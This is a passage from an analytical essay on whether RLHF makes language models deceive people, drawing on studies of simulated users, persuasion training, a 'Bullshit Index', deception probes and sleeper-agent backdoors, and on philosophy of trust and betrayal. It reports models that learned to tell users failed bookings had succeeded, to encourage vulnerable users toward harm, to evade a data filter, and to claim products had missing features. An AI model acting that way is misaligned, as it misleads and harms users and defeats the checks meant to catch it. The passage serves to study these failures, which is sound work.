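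The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and then repeated the process with fresh conversations. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of situation:

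- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and rates the model highly for encouraging it.
- In *booking-assistance*, a user wants a ticket or a reservation, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see that it has failed.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and is in a better mood later in the conversation after trying it.
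- In *political-questions*, a user hints at a political opinion and likes to hear agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four. The booking case is the closest to the tenant's. Simulated users marked the model down for admitting that the booking had failed. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The assistant in Lang and colleagues' example hid its error messages in a similar way, but here a language model learned the behaviour in conversation.

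Few real users may reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users in *therapy-talk* vulnerable in this way, and gave the model background notes that hinted at who was easily led. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to give them harmful encouragement, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. In one variation, vulnerable users differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to tell them apart even faster. In another, there was no initial difference, so the model had to find out who was vulnerable during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

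This makes the behaviour hard to find by testing. When Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the models often scored no worse than before training. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original.

The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

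Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before answering, which they had not trained it to do. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. The researchers are wary of treating this text as a record of how the model produced its answer, because earlier research found that the two can differ.

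These results depend on simulated users whose preferences the researchers had largely specified. The booking tool failed every time, and the researchers admit that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to improve a user's later ratings. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations and did not try to estimate how often it does. They repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and found similar behaviour, so it was not peculiar to one model.

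They had no human test of their own, so to support the claim that real people would be affected, they cited the study by Wen and colleagues, which had just appeared. Carroll, among others, has since weakened that support. The critics may well be right that user feedback is the more dangerous kind, but their case rests on what has happened in released products and on the logic of the incentive. The laboratory experiment with real people is still disputed.

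A user's rating can be a poor guide even if the user is neither vulnerable nor careless. Williams and colleagues note that people often give feedback before they know how things have turned out. The tenant would probably have given her assistant a thumbs-up on the day she asked about her lease. The landlord's demand came after the conversation had ended, and training on her rating would have reinforced the assistant's answer.

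### Competing for an audience

A model can also learn from an audience that chooses between competing messages. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message. A language model simulating 20 different people chose between them, and the researchers trained the writing model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variation, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. They instructed it to stay truthful throughout.

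GPT-4o then compared each message with the source material and flagged misrepresentation, invented facts and other faults. Faults became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and fault type. Many of the faults were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the article had reported at least 78.

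The percentages that El and Zou emphasise are large partly because the faults were initially rare. Invented facts in the Qwen model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In the Llama model's posts, they fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same kind of training. In the abstract, El and Zou also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

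El and Zou tested some of the sales pitches on real people, who compared a pitch from before training with one from after it and said which made them more likely to buy. They chose the later pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). So training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people, which is some reason to take simulated users seriously. But the test measured only which pitch people preferred, not whether they believed anything false, and GPT-4o found no misrepresentation in the great majority of the later pitches.

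### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Wen and colleagues' human test on a current model. Such a test could come out either way. Newer models can take in a whole lease or a long story, and the repaired experiment suggests that RLHF will favour accuracy more when the model can achieve it. But the errors that remain may still be harder to catch.

The outcome would also depend on how much of the model's training relied on people's judgement. Automatic checks are an alternative, but they are only as good as their coverage, as the difference between two easy tests and the full set showed in the programming task. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for advice about a lease, so for answers like the tenant's, a developer still has to depend on a person or another model to read the document.

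## Is it deception, error or indifference to the truth?

If the tenant's assistant misread clause 14, its answer was an honest error. If it processed the clause correctly and cited it anyway, the answer looks more like deception. If the answer didn't depend on what the clause said at all, it is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. The tenant would have read the same words in each case, so deciding which label is right takes evidence about what information the model had and why training favoured such answers.

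### Deceiving on purpose

On the traditional account, to deceive someone is to intentionally give them a belief one thinks is false. A letting agent who knows the notice period but states a shorter one to get a tenant's signature deceives her, whereas an agent who misremembers it misleads her without deceiving her. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a similar definition for language models. It defines deceit as an output that misrepresents information the system has, where the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. The objective may come from outside the system, for instance from a prompt.

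Intention can be defined by behaviour alone, without referring to anything like a human state of mind. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses such a definition from earlier formal work. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. If the agent would accept the other course were the outcome guaranteed anyway, it was acting for the sake of the outcome.

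In the paper's example, a defender who is usually strong but occasionally weak faces an opponent who attacks only when the defender retreats. The defender's best plan is to always hold its ground, even when weak. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the defender would switch to the honest plan of holding its ground when strong and retreating when weak. So when it holds its ground, it intends to prevent an attack.

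The tenant's assistant is harder to classify. If the raters had been certain to approve every answer, training would not have favoured irrelevant citations, so the model and its training together pass something like this test. But training had finished before the tenant asked her question. If the finished model would have cited clause 14 even after learning that its answer would win approval with or without the citation, then by this test the model itself has no such intention.

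### Misleading because it pays

Biologists call some animal signals deceptive without assuming that the animals have intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. They flash this way because doing so helped their ancestors get food. On a functional account, this counts as deception because the signal misleads and the benefit of misleading explains why the sender produces it.

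For a language model, the closest thing to such a benefit is reward during training, which makes the rewarded kind of answer more common. Whether the functional account applies therefore depends on why raters approved an answer. If they approved a false answer for its friendly tone, its falsehood does not explain its success. The tenant's assistant fits the account better, because raters approved its citations because they assumed the clauses supported the answers.

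Wen and colleagues' models are a less clear case of functional deception. Their training selected answers that satisfied stand-ins for human judgement, and the evaluators whom the answers later misled took no part in it, so misleading them was a by-product. One could still call this indirect functional deception, since the stand-ins imitated people.

Shkolnikov discusses a broader definition from Park and colleagues (2024), who define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, an AI can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own. The definition covers bluffing in poker, sycophancy and people's malicious use of AI text. It works well for classifying risks, since the tenant owes the same rent whatever caused the misleading answer. Shkolnikov considers it too coarse to explain why a model gave such an answer.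 A model may repeat a popular misconception just because its training text contained it.

### Bullshit, soft and hard

In a 1986 essay, Frankfurt described bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to depart from it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that this describes the false statements of language models better than the usual word, "hallucinations". A Language Log post about their article, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the bullshitter does have a motive, but one "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are".

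Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech produced without concern for the truth and with no hidden agenda. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. An estate agent who praises every flat in the same words while pretending to assess each one honestly is producing the hard kind. Hicks and colleagues conclude that language models clearly meet at least one of the definitions. The soft one is easier to meet because it does not require an intention.

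But the standard for soft bullshit may be too easy to meet. Hicks and colleagues apply the idea to the overall activity of language models, including their true answers. If everything a model produces is bullshit, we can't use the label to identify what RLHF changed.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* defends the word "bullshit" on the grounds that "hallucinating", a term from human psychology, may encourage people to attribute human features to a program. The article also warns that attributing agency to programs can shift blame away from the people behind them. The term "hard bullshit" carries some of the same risk, because it attributes an intention to the program.

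### Putting a number on indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, treat indifference as a matter of degree and try to measure it. They propose the Bullshit Index, which compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. The belief, *p*, is the probability between 0 and 1 that the model gives to a statement's being true. The claim, *y*, is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

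1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

*r* = (average *p* when *y* is 1 − average *p* when *y* is 0) / σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and *q* is the share of statements that the model asserts.

Suppose a customer who wants 5G asks a shop assistant about four phones. The assistant gives phones A and B each a 90% chance of having it, and phones C and D each a 10% chance. The standard deviation of these four probabilities is 0.4. The table shows four ways the assistant could answer.

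| Answers | A (0.9) | B (0.9) | C (0.1) | D (0.1) | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the beliefs | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse the beliefs | no | no | yes | yes | −1 | 0 |
| Ignore the beliefs | yes | no | yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| Nearly always "yes" | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.58 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the average belief is 0.633 for the phones that got a "yes" and 0.1 for the phone that got a "no". The difference, 0.533, divided by 0.4 is 1.33. Three-quarters of the answers were "yes", and the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.433. Multiplying 1.33 by 0.433 gives about 0.58.

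A low index does not mean that a speaker is honest. An assistant that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score 0, as an honest one would, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues therefore also check whether *r* is positive or negative. Honest mistakes score low too, because someone who sincerely repeats a false belief about a phone is still saying what they believe.

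The index works less well for people who lie only when the truth is unwelcome. One assistant might say "yes" to everything without checking. Another might check every phone, tell the truth about the good ones and lie about the bad ones. Both would say "yes" four times, and the formula would give no result for either, because it needs at least one "no". If each instead said "no" about phone D only, both would score 0.42, even though Frankfurt would call the first a bullshitter and the second a liar.

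### What training did to a shop assistant

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of RLHF in a simulated online shop. A customer asks for a product with a particular feature but sees only the prices of three options, while the assistant also sees product information. In 1,200 scenarios this information showed that the cheapest option had the feature, in another 1,200 it showed that the option lacked it, and in a third 1,200 it left the feature out. The researchers tested two small models, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

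The table gives the percentage of answers that claimed the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| Product information | Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF | Llama-2-7b, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Does not specify | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

In one case, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The product information listed the button for two models but did not specify whether the third, the cheapest, had one. Before RLHF, the assistant pointed this out. Afterwards, it told the customer that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest. Across the cases where the feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8b left the matter uncertain 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards.

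Liang and colleagues report that the Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 before RLHF to 0.665 after it, which means the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims weakened from about 0.62 to about 0.34. They conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it. RLHF raised the rate of positive claims most where the model's measured belief was low.

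After RLHF, Llama-3-8b was not completely indifferent to the truth. It claimed the feature in 97.8% of cases where the product had it and 67.9% of cases where the product lacked it, so the product information still affected its answers, though much less than before.

Liang and colleagues stress that false claims increased more when the truth was unknown (by 64 percentage points) than when the model had been told that the feature was missing (by 56). But the proportional increase was larger when the model had been told, nearly sixfold compared with fourfold. So these results don't show that training mainly taught the model to fill gaps in its information.

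### How far to trust the measurements

To measure belief, the researchers asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the product had the feature. They took the probability of the first token of the reply as the strength of the belief. There was no option for "unknown", even when the product information didn't mention the feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty and that the index suits fairly simple tasks. This problem matters less in the cases where the product lacked the feature, because the prompt included that fact and the false claims can be counted without measuring belief.

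A language model also sorted the assistant's claims into positive, negative and uncertain, which is a fairly simple task. In another part of the study, an AI judge had the harder task of finding empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. When 1,200 people tried to identify these faults, they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. The AI judge agreed with the majority in 70 to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of the people agreed.

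Paltering matters because someone can deceive without saying anything false. The researchers estimated that it became much more harmful after RLHF. Before RLHF, their measure of how well a customer's purchase turned out was 0.49 lower when an answer contained paltering, and afterwards it was 0.89 lower. The judge's instructions described paltering as an intentional omission, but the judge saw only text, so it could detect that an answer left out something important but not why.

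The paper also gives figures for larger models, but these are less useful here. On a separate set of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, both close to complete indifference. The correlations printed beside these scores are −0.48 and −0.13, but the formula would turn those into scores of 0.52 and 0.87. The table probably has a misplaced decimal point, because all six of its pairs would fit if the correlations were a tenth of their printed size.

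Even if the scores are right, they may not show indifference. Liang and colleagues calculated them only from scenarios whose prompts stated a drawback, such as a fund's high risk, and checked whether the model disclosed it. A model that read the prompts correctly would believe nearly all of these statements. Because its beliefs would vary so little, the correlation could be close to zero however often it disclosed the drawback. Some prompts also cast the model as a salesperson, so its silence about a drawback may partly reflect the role. Without versions of these models from before RLHF to compare, we also can't tell from the scores what RLHF contributed.

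### A probe that found nothing

If a model conceals something it has worked out, its internal activity might reveal the concealment. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small program that predicts a property of the model's output from that activity. They adapted a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues had tested on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt.

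The original method uses two short dialogues in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity for a new program lies along it. Wen and colleagues replaced this simple measurement with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result.

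When given one of the sleeper agent's bad programs and a good one, the probe rated the bad one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little or no better than chance.

They infer that misleading behaviour that arises on its own may differ from the kind researchers plant. On one reading, the model represents its errors internally, but in a form that a probe developed for planted faults cannot detect. That would be worrying, because developers might test detectors on planted faults and then wrongly trust those detectors on real products.

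The other reading is that Wen and colleagues' model had nothing to conceal. The sleeper agent's trigger switched on a distinct way of working, and the probe may have been detecting that switch. Wen and colleagues' model was trying to solve difficult problems and often failing. If it did not represent its wrong programs as wrong, there was no such knowledge for a probe to find.

The probe result does not show which of these readings is right, because it does not establish what the model knew. Shkolnikov cites Cooney, Africa and Irving, who argue that researchers should test lie detectors on models that can be shown to have information that contradicts what they say. The shop experiment comes closer to meeting this condition, since the prompt contained the fact that the assistant contradicted. A probe that separated the assistant's true claims from its false ones in that experiment would be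 better evidence of concealment than any result on programs the model may simply have got wrong.

### From a misleading output to a strategy

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, uses two coin flips to illustrate the difference between a misleading output and a deceptive process. One decides whether a system will announce that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and hides the fact. Anyone who judged by the result would call the system deceitful, but the coin flip that made it hide the trade did not depend on what the user would believe.

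He separates four things researchers would have to establish and tests each on two mid-sized open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

The first is that the model already had the relevant information or commitment when it gave the misleading answer. Researchers often try to show this by asking the model afterwards, but the later question changes the text the model is processing. Shkolnikov told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options, because no choice had existed. When he put a choice in the prompt instead, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. A later answer is therefore good evidence when researchers can show that the information was there from the start.

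The second is that the model favoured the false answer. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so they sometimes produce an answer they rated as less likely. Testing this claim therefore requires the model's scores for the true and false answers before one is picked. In a test with an equipment log, false answers appeared even where the models had favoured the true one. Where the settings allowed a false answer at all, about one answer in five was false.

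The third possibility is that the model favoured the false answer because it would mislead someone. To test this, researchers have to vary whether the recipient can be misled. Shkolnikov used a simulated trader that had acted on an inside tip, and asked it whether it had received such information. In some versions its manager already knew about the tip, so denying it could not fool her. When she did not know, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. With positively framed questions it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and with negatively framed ones only 8 and 1.

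The fourth is that the strategy originated in the model. Researchers would have to rule out the prompt, the training data and the surrounding software as its source. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the trader a reason to conceal the tip with one that also told it how to do so. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He knows of no experiment, including his own, that has established the fourth point.

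A disposition that comes from RLHF fails the fourth point almost by definition, since training supplied it. But a confidence trickster who learned his trick from someone else still deceives his victims, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. The fourth point has more to do with whether a model can be blamed for a trait it didn't choose than with whether it deceived anyone.

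The shop experiment does well on the first point because the product information was in the prompt. It does fairly well on the second because a rise from 11.8% to 67.9% over 1,200 scenarios is too large to attribute to a few unlucky tokens. However, the researchers did not report the scores that Shkolnikov would want.

Its evidence on the third is suggestive. After RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed a missing feature in 67.9% of cases but denied a feature that the product had in only 1.2%, so nearly all of its clear falsehoods were the kind that please customers. Shkolnikov treats such an imbalance as evidence that the advantage of misleading affects a model's preference. But a habit of telling customers that products have what they want would produce the same imbalance. Liang and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by adding customers who have already read the specifications. If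 the assistant became more accurate with them, its false claims would depend on whether the customer could be fooled.

### The lesson from ape language

Researchers have read too much into behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange. Nim may have learned only that making a lot of signs brought the treat sooner, which Summerfield and colleagues liken to reward hacking.

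Summerfield and colleagues object to studies that describe models as knowing, wanting or pretending when a more ordinary explanation would do. In one chess study, researchers counted an unexpected move as a possible attempt to confuse the opponent, although it could have been a bad move. Reports of deception also often fail to rule out factual errors. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible, and they accept that researchers may reasonably define mental states by what those states do. They ask for control conditions and for language that the evidence supports.

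By that standard, the shop experiment is better than many. It compares the same models before and after training, and the researchers prompted the assistant to help customers, not to sell by any means. Their term "positive deception" is more questionable, because Liang and colleagues apply it to every positive claim about a missing or unspecified feature, even if the claim comes from a misreading. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7b made such claims about 18.8% of the products that lacked the feature, and many of those may have been a small model's mistakes. The large rise after training needs another explanation, but a disposition to please is a simpler explanation than a plan to deceive.

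### Which label fits which finding

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model usually lacked the relevant part of the story and made up quotations to support a guess. This is best described as soft bullshit. It was not a lie about the answer, because the model had no answer to hide, and "error" is too mild, because a person who invented quotations from a book they had barely opened would be doing more than making a mistake. That person would also be pretending to have read the book, which would make it hard bullshit, but nothing in the experiment shows that the model intended to pretend.

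The programming task is closer to error. The model wrote programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones, and there is no evidence that it recognized the failures. Its programs misled people because the training reward missed the same errors as the people checking them. This does not count as deception on the traditional account, but it may on the broad definition from Park and colleagues, since the errors were systematic and the training rewarded something other than correctness.

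In the shop experiment, when the product information didn't mention a feature, the assistant had no fact to contradict, and its confident claims were bullshit. When the information showed that the feature was missing and the assistant asserted that the product had it, the claim was much closer to deception. This second case fits the functional account, because training rewarded the assistant for satisfying customers and the false claim satisfied them. The traditional account also requires that the assistant made the claim in order to mislead the customer, which no one has tested.

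Williams and colleagues' booking assistant belongs with this second group, because it could see that the booking had failed. When filtering stopped it from claiming success, it learned to steer users away from booking. This fits a functional explanation better than a fixed habit of saying "yes", because training kept producing behaviour that avoided the bad rating.

Unlike the reading model, the tenant's assistant had the full text, but it is unclear whether it could extract the relevant fact from the lease. Its developer could test this by giving it many leases and asking, in separate conversations, what a particular clause covers and whether the tenant can leave early. If it regularly identified a clause as being about subletting but cited the same clause as a right to leave, misreading would be a poor explanation. If it could not say what the clauses covered, its citations would be closer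 to the invented quotations, and the tenant would have relied on an assistant that could not determine whether she could leave.

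## Do the people misled have a relationship with the model that could be betrayed?

A stranger can lie to someone without betraying them, so even proof that the assistant deceived the tenant would not show that it betrayed her. The main accounts of betrayal tie it to a relationship between the two parties, though they differ on what kind. The rater, the developer and the tenant each dealt with the model differently, so the answer may differ between them.

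### Trust within a joint enterprise

In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Stout explains betrayal by first explaining trust. On his view, to trust someone is to do your part in a joint enterprise and rely on them to do theirs. Two people who separately buy presents for the same friend share a goal, but neither is trusting the other, because their efforts are independent. Kant's neighbours relied on him when they set their clocks by him, but they weren't trusting him in this sense either, because they had no joint enterprise with him.

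Stout counts many kinds of interaction as collaboration. For example, a soldier who comes out of the bushes waving a white flag is collaborating with the enemy who holds fire, because surrender requires both of them. Telling someone something also requires two people, since the speaker has to say what they know and the hearer has to accept it. The tenant did her part as the hearer when she supplied the lease, asked her question and accepted the answer. It is harder to say whether the assistant was working with her or was only a tool she was using, and Stout leaves open what separates working together from working independently.

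People can trust in this sense without feeling any trust. The soldier may be fairly sure that the enemy will shoot, but if he surrenders because he has no better option, he is trusting them not to shoot. Stout says much the same about Jesus, who kept Judas among the apostles even though he knew what Judas would do.

### Loyalty and its rivals

According to Stout, a breach of trust is a betrayal when someone was trusted to stay loyal and didn't. Suppose a gang plans a bank robbery and relies on its getaway driver to steal a fast car. She lets the gang down if she fails to bring one, but she betrays them if she tells the police about the plan. The gang trusted her both to bring the car and to stay loyal, and the robbery fails either way. Stout's other examples follow the same pattern.

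| Relationship | A failure that is not a betrayal | A betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Gang and getaway driver | She doesn't bring the car | She informs the police |
| Editor and author | He misses the deadline | He sends the finished paper to a rival journal |
| Friends | One won't get up at 2 a.m. to collect the other | One won't stand up for the other against an attack |
| Monogamous couple | One stops loving the other | One has an affair |
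| Football team | A forward doesn't make the expected run | A player throws a match for a gambling syndicate |

Every case in the last column involves an outsider. Here Stout follows the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued in *Loyalty* (1993) that loyalty always has three parties. A can be loyal to B only if some C might compete with B for A's allegiance. C, who is "always lurking in the wings", could be another lover, an enemy nation or a hostile company. Whitman points out in a review, also titled *Loyalty*, that Fletcher was more concerned with people's ties to groups than with relationships between individuals. Rivals may be harder to find where groups are not competing.

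The philosopher John Kleinig objects that a friend can show loyalty just by going to some trouble, such as taking a long flight to be best man at a wedding, even when no third party is involved. Stout replies that this shows love, and that a friend who would do anything except take one's side against other people has a poor claim to be called loyal. Stout's reply is partly a choice about how to use the word "loyal". But that usage fits betrayal well enough, since few people would say a friend had betrayed them merely by not making an effort.

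Betrayal also requires a relationship that includes a commitment to loyalty. On the way to the bank, the gang meets a passer-by who promises not to tell the police but then does. Stout thinks the passer-by has breached the gang's trust without betraying them, because he was never a member. Stout also describes a man who always uses the same barber but goes to a competitor one day because he is in a hurry. The man may feel like a traitor, but he never committed himself to one barber.

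### Thick relations and important ones

The philosopher Avishai Margalit pays less attention to rivals and more to what the two parties share. In *On Betrayal* (2017), he treats betrayal as damage to thick relations, and The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that "where there is no thick relation there is no betrayal". He models thick relations on family and friendship, but they can also hold between fellow believers or fellow citizens, who share a history. Thin relations hold between strangers who share only their humanity.

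One of Margalit's examples is Bernie Madoff, who ran an investment fraud and used his ties to the Jewish community to find clients. Hawkins (2018), in *Avishai Margalit. On Betrayal*, quotes Margalit's view that cheating a Jewish acquaintance was morally no different from cheating a gentile, but was also a betrayal. Margalit uses "morality" for what people owe to anyone and "ethics" for what they owe within thick relations. Hawkins doubts that loyalty should be so central to ethics if it makes defrauding a stranger a lesser wrong. His doubt is relevant to the tenant, who would owe the same rent with or without a thick relation.

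The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks thin relations can be betrayed too. At Munich in 1938, Britain agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Few Britons had close ties with the Czechs, but the reviewer says Britain still betrayed them. Ashenden and Hess (2022), in *Think and thin*, also criticise the distinction between thick and thin and prefer the political theorist Judith Shklar's account of betrayal. If these critics are right, the tenant could have a claim without any shared past with the assistant. But at Munich Britain gave way to the Czechs' enemy rather than merely failing strangers, so Fletcher's third party was present even though the relation was thin.

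Zac Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012), asks how feeling betrayed differs from feeling disappointed. Either can involve anger, sadness or disgust, so the difference can't lie in the emotion. He concludes that people who feel betrayed are upset that an important relationship has been ruptured. Such relationships include what he calls the trust norm, under which one party owes the other good will because the other is counting on them. The norm applies to friends, partners and parents, and may apply to doctors.

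A customer doesn't normally have a relationship with her dry cleaner that could be betrayed. If her new shirt comes back torn, she will probably be angry and disappointed, and Cogley sees no need to call that betrayal. But if she and the dry cleaner have talked about their lives for years and shown real concern for each other, she may come to think of him as more than someone she does business with. Then she could feel betrayed, and whether that was reasonable would depend on what had happened between them.

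Stout notes that Cogley does not explain the importance of a relationship in terms of loyalty. Cogley's account can therefore cover the tenant more easily, since a relationship could be important to her without excluding anybody. On the account in O'Neil's *Betraying Trust*, trusting someone can be a way of honouring them, and betrayal is a failure to vindicate that honour. It would be a stretch to say that the tenant honoured the assistant by pasting in her lease.

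### Whether anyone can trust an AI

Ryan argues that people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. If he is right, they have no trust for it to betray. On his account, someone who trusts another party has confidence in them, believes them competent, is vulnerable to what they do, may feel betrayed if they fail, and thinks they act from good will or a commitment. He argues that an AI can meet the first three conditions but fails the last two because it has no feelings or responsibility.

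Ryan discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative. Ryan adds that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

In 2020 he limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific or limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. An assistant that reads leases, writes programs and plans holidays is broader than a fraud detector. Breadth alone would not give it feelings or make it responsible, so much of the argument may still apply, but someone would have to show that it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes a more permissive view from the philosopher Karen Jones, who wrote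 in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Jones held that a trusted agent must have a will, but she interpreted "will" broadly enough to include companies and government bodies.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to have. He compares accounts that limit trust to agents with accounts that don't, such as C. Thi Nguyen's. Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and the tenant trusted her assistant in this sense if she gave notice without looking at clause 14.

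Viehoff judges the two families of accounts by whether they separate trust from reliance, explain cooperation, make sense of people's feelings when trust fails, and leave room for distrust. Neither is clearly better. He thinks it would not matter which concept people chose if everyone used the same one and knew which it was.

Ryan worries about people who confuse the two senses of trust. They might say they trust an AI in the thin sense while still expecting the good will and accountability that go with the fuller one, which would suit companies that want to avoid blame. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is so common. He cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought an AI could be trustworthy were no more likely to hold it fully responsible. He also points out that if the narrower concept rules out trusting a machine, it rules out distrusting one too, and people lose a useful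 way of objecting to technology that large companies more or less force on them.

Viehoff finds the best-known arguments against extending trust to AI inconclusive, but he does not conclude that people should extend it. He says it is unclear whether anyone can reach a verdict without knowing more about how people would use the words.

He has more difficulty with betrayal. Philip Nickel proposes that people can trust an AI system and blame its designers. Viehoff replies that if the sense of betrayal is aimed at the designers, the trust should be too. He suggests instead that trust needs only a weaker reaction, a jolt when something one had stopped questioning suddenly fails. A violinist might feel it if her bow broke during a concert. Viehoff grants that this probably falls short of full betrayal. So even if the tenant trusted her assistant, on Nguyen's account, that is no reason to think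 it could betray her as the informer betrayed the gang.

### The rater

The rater's job was to find errors, so she expected some. On Stout's account, expecting errors need not rule out trust, as the example of the surrendering soldier shows. But Stout also says that people trust each other in the course of doing what they are supposed to do. If the rater was supposed to check citations and accepted one because it gave a clause number, she relied on the assistant without trusting it, like an examiner fooled by a candidate's bluff.

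If nobody could look up a clause within the three-minute limit, then the developer had designed the job so that she had to accept clause numbers without checking them, and it would be harder to say that she had failed to do her part. But her joint enterprise was with the developer, and she had no reason to think that the assistant was on her side against anyone.

The raters rewarded answers that looked correct because they wanted correct answers, so the objection that the model gave them what they rewarded hardly excuses it. A dealer who sells a forged drawing can hardly defend himself by pointing out that the collector picked it, because she chose it believing it was genuine. Similarly, a rater who preferred the answer citing clause 14 chose it believing that the lease supported it.

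Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts, so the evaluators had a reason to want the truth. They were testing a finished model, but the same motive could lead a rater to reward a false answer that she believed during training. She would then be rewarding something she didn't want, without being inconsistent.

This reply covers only raters who wanted correct answers. Some may have preferred agreement because it seemed kinder, as Shapira and colleagues suggested, and a rater who knowingly rewarded a comforting falsehood has little to complain about. Even for the others, the reply shows only that the model misled them. That isn't enough for betrayal, just as the dealer who cheated the collector didn't betray her unless he was also her friend or agent.

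### The developer

The developer relied on the scores much as a cook relies on a thermometer. It was working on a shared project with the raters, who could have let it down by being careless. Its dealings with the model were different, because it was shaping the model's behaviour by rewarding some answers over others.

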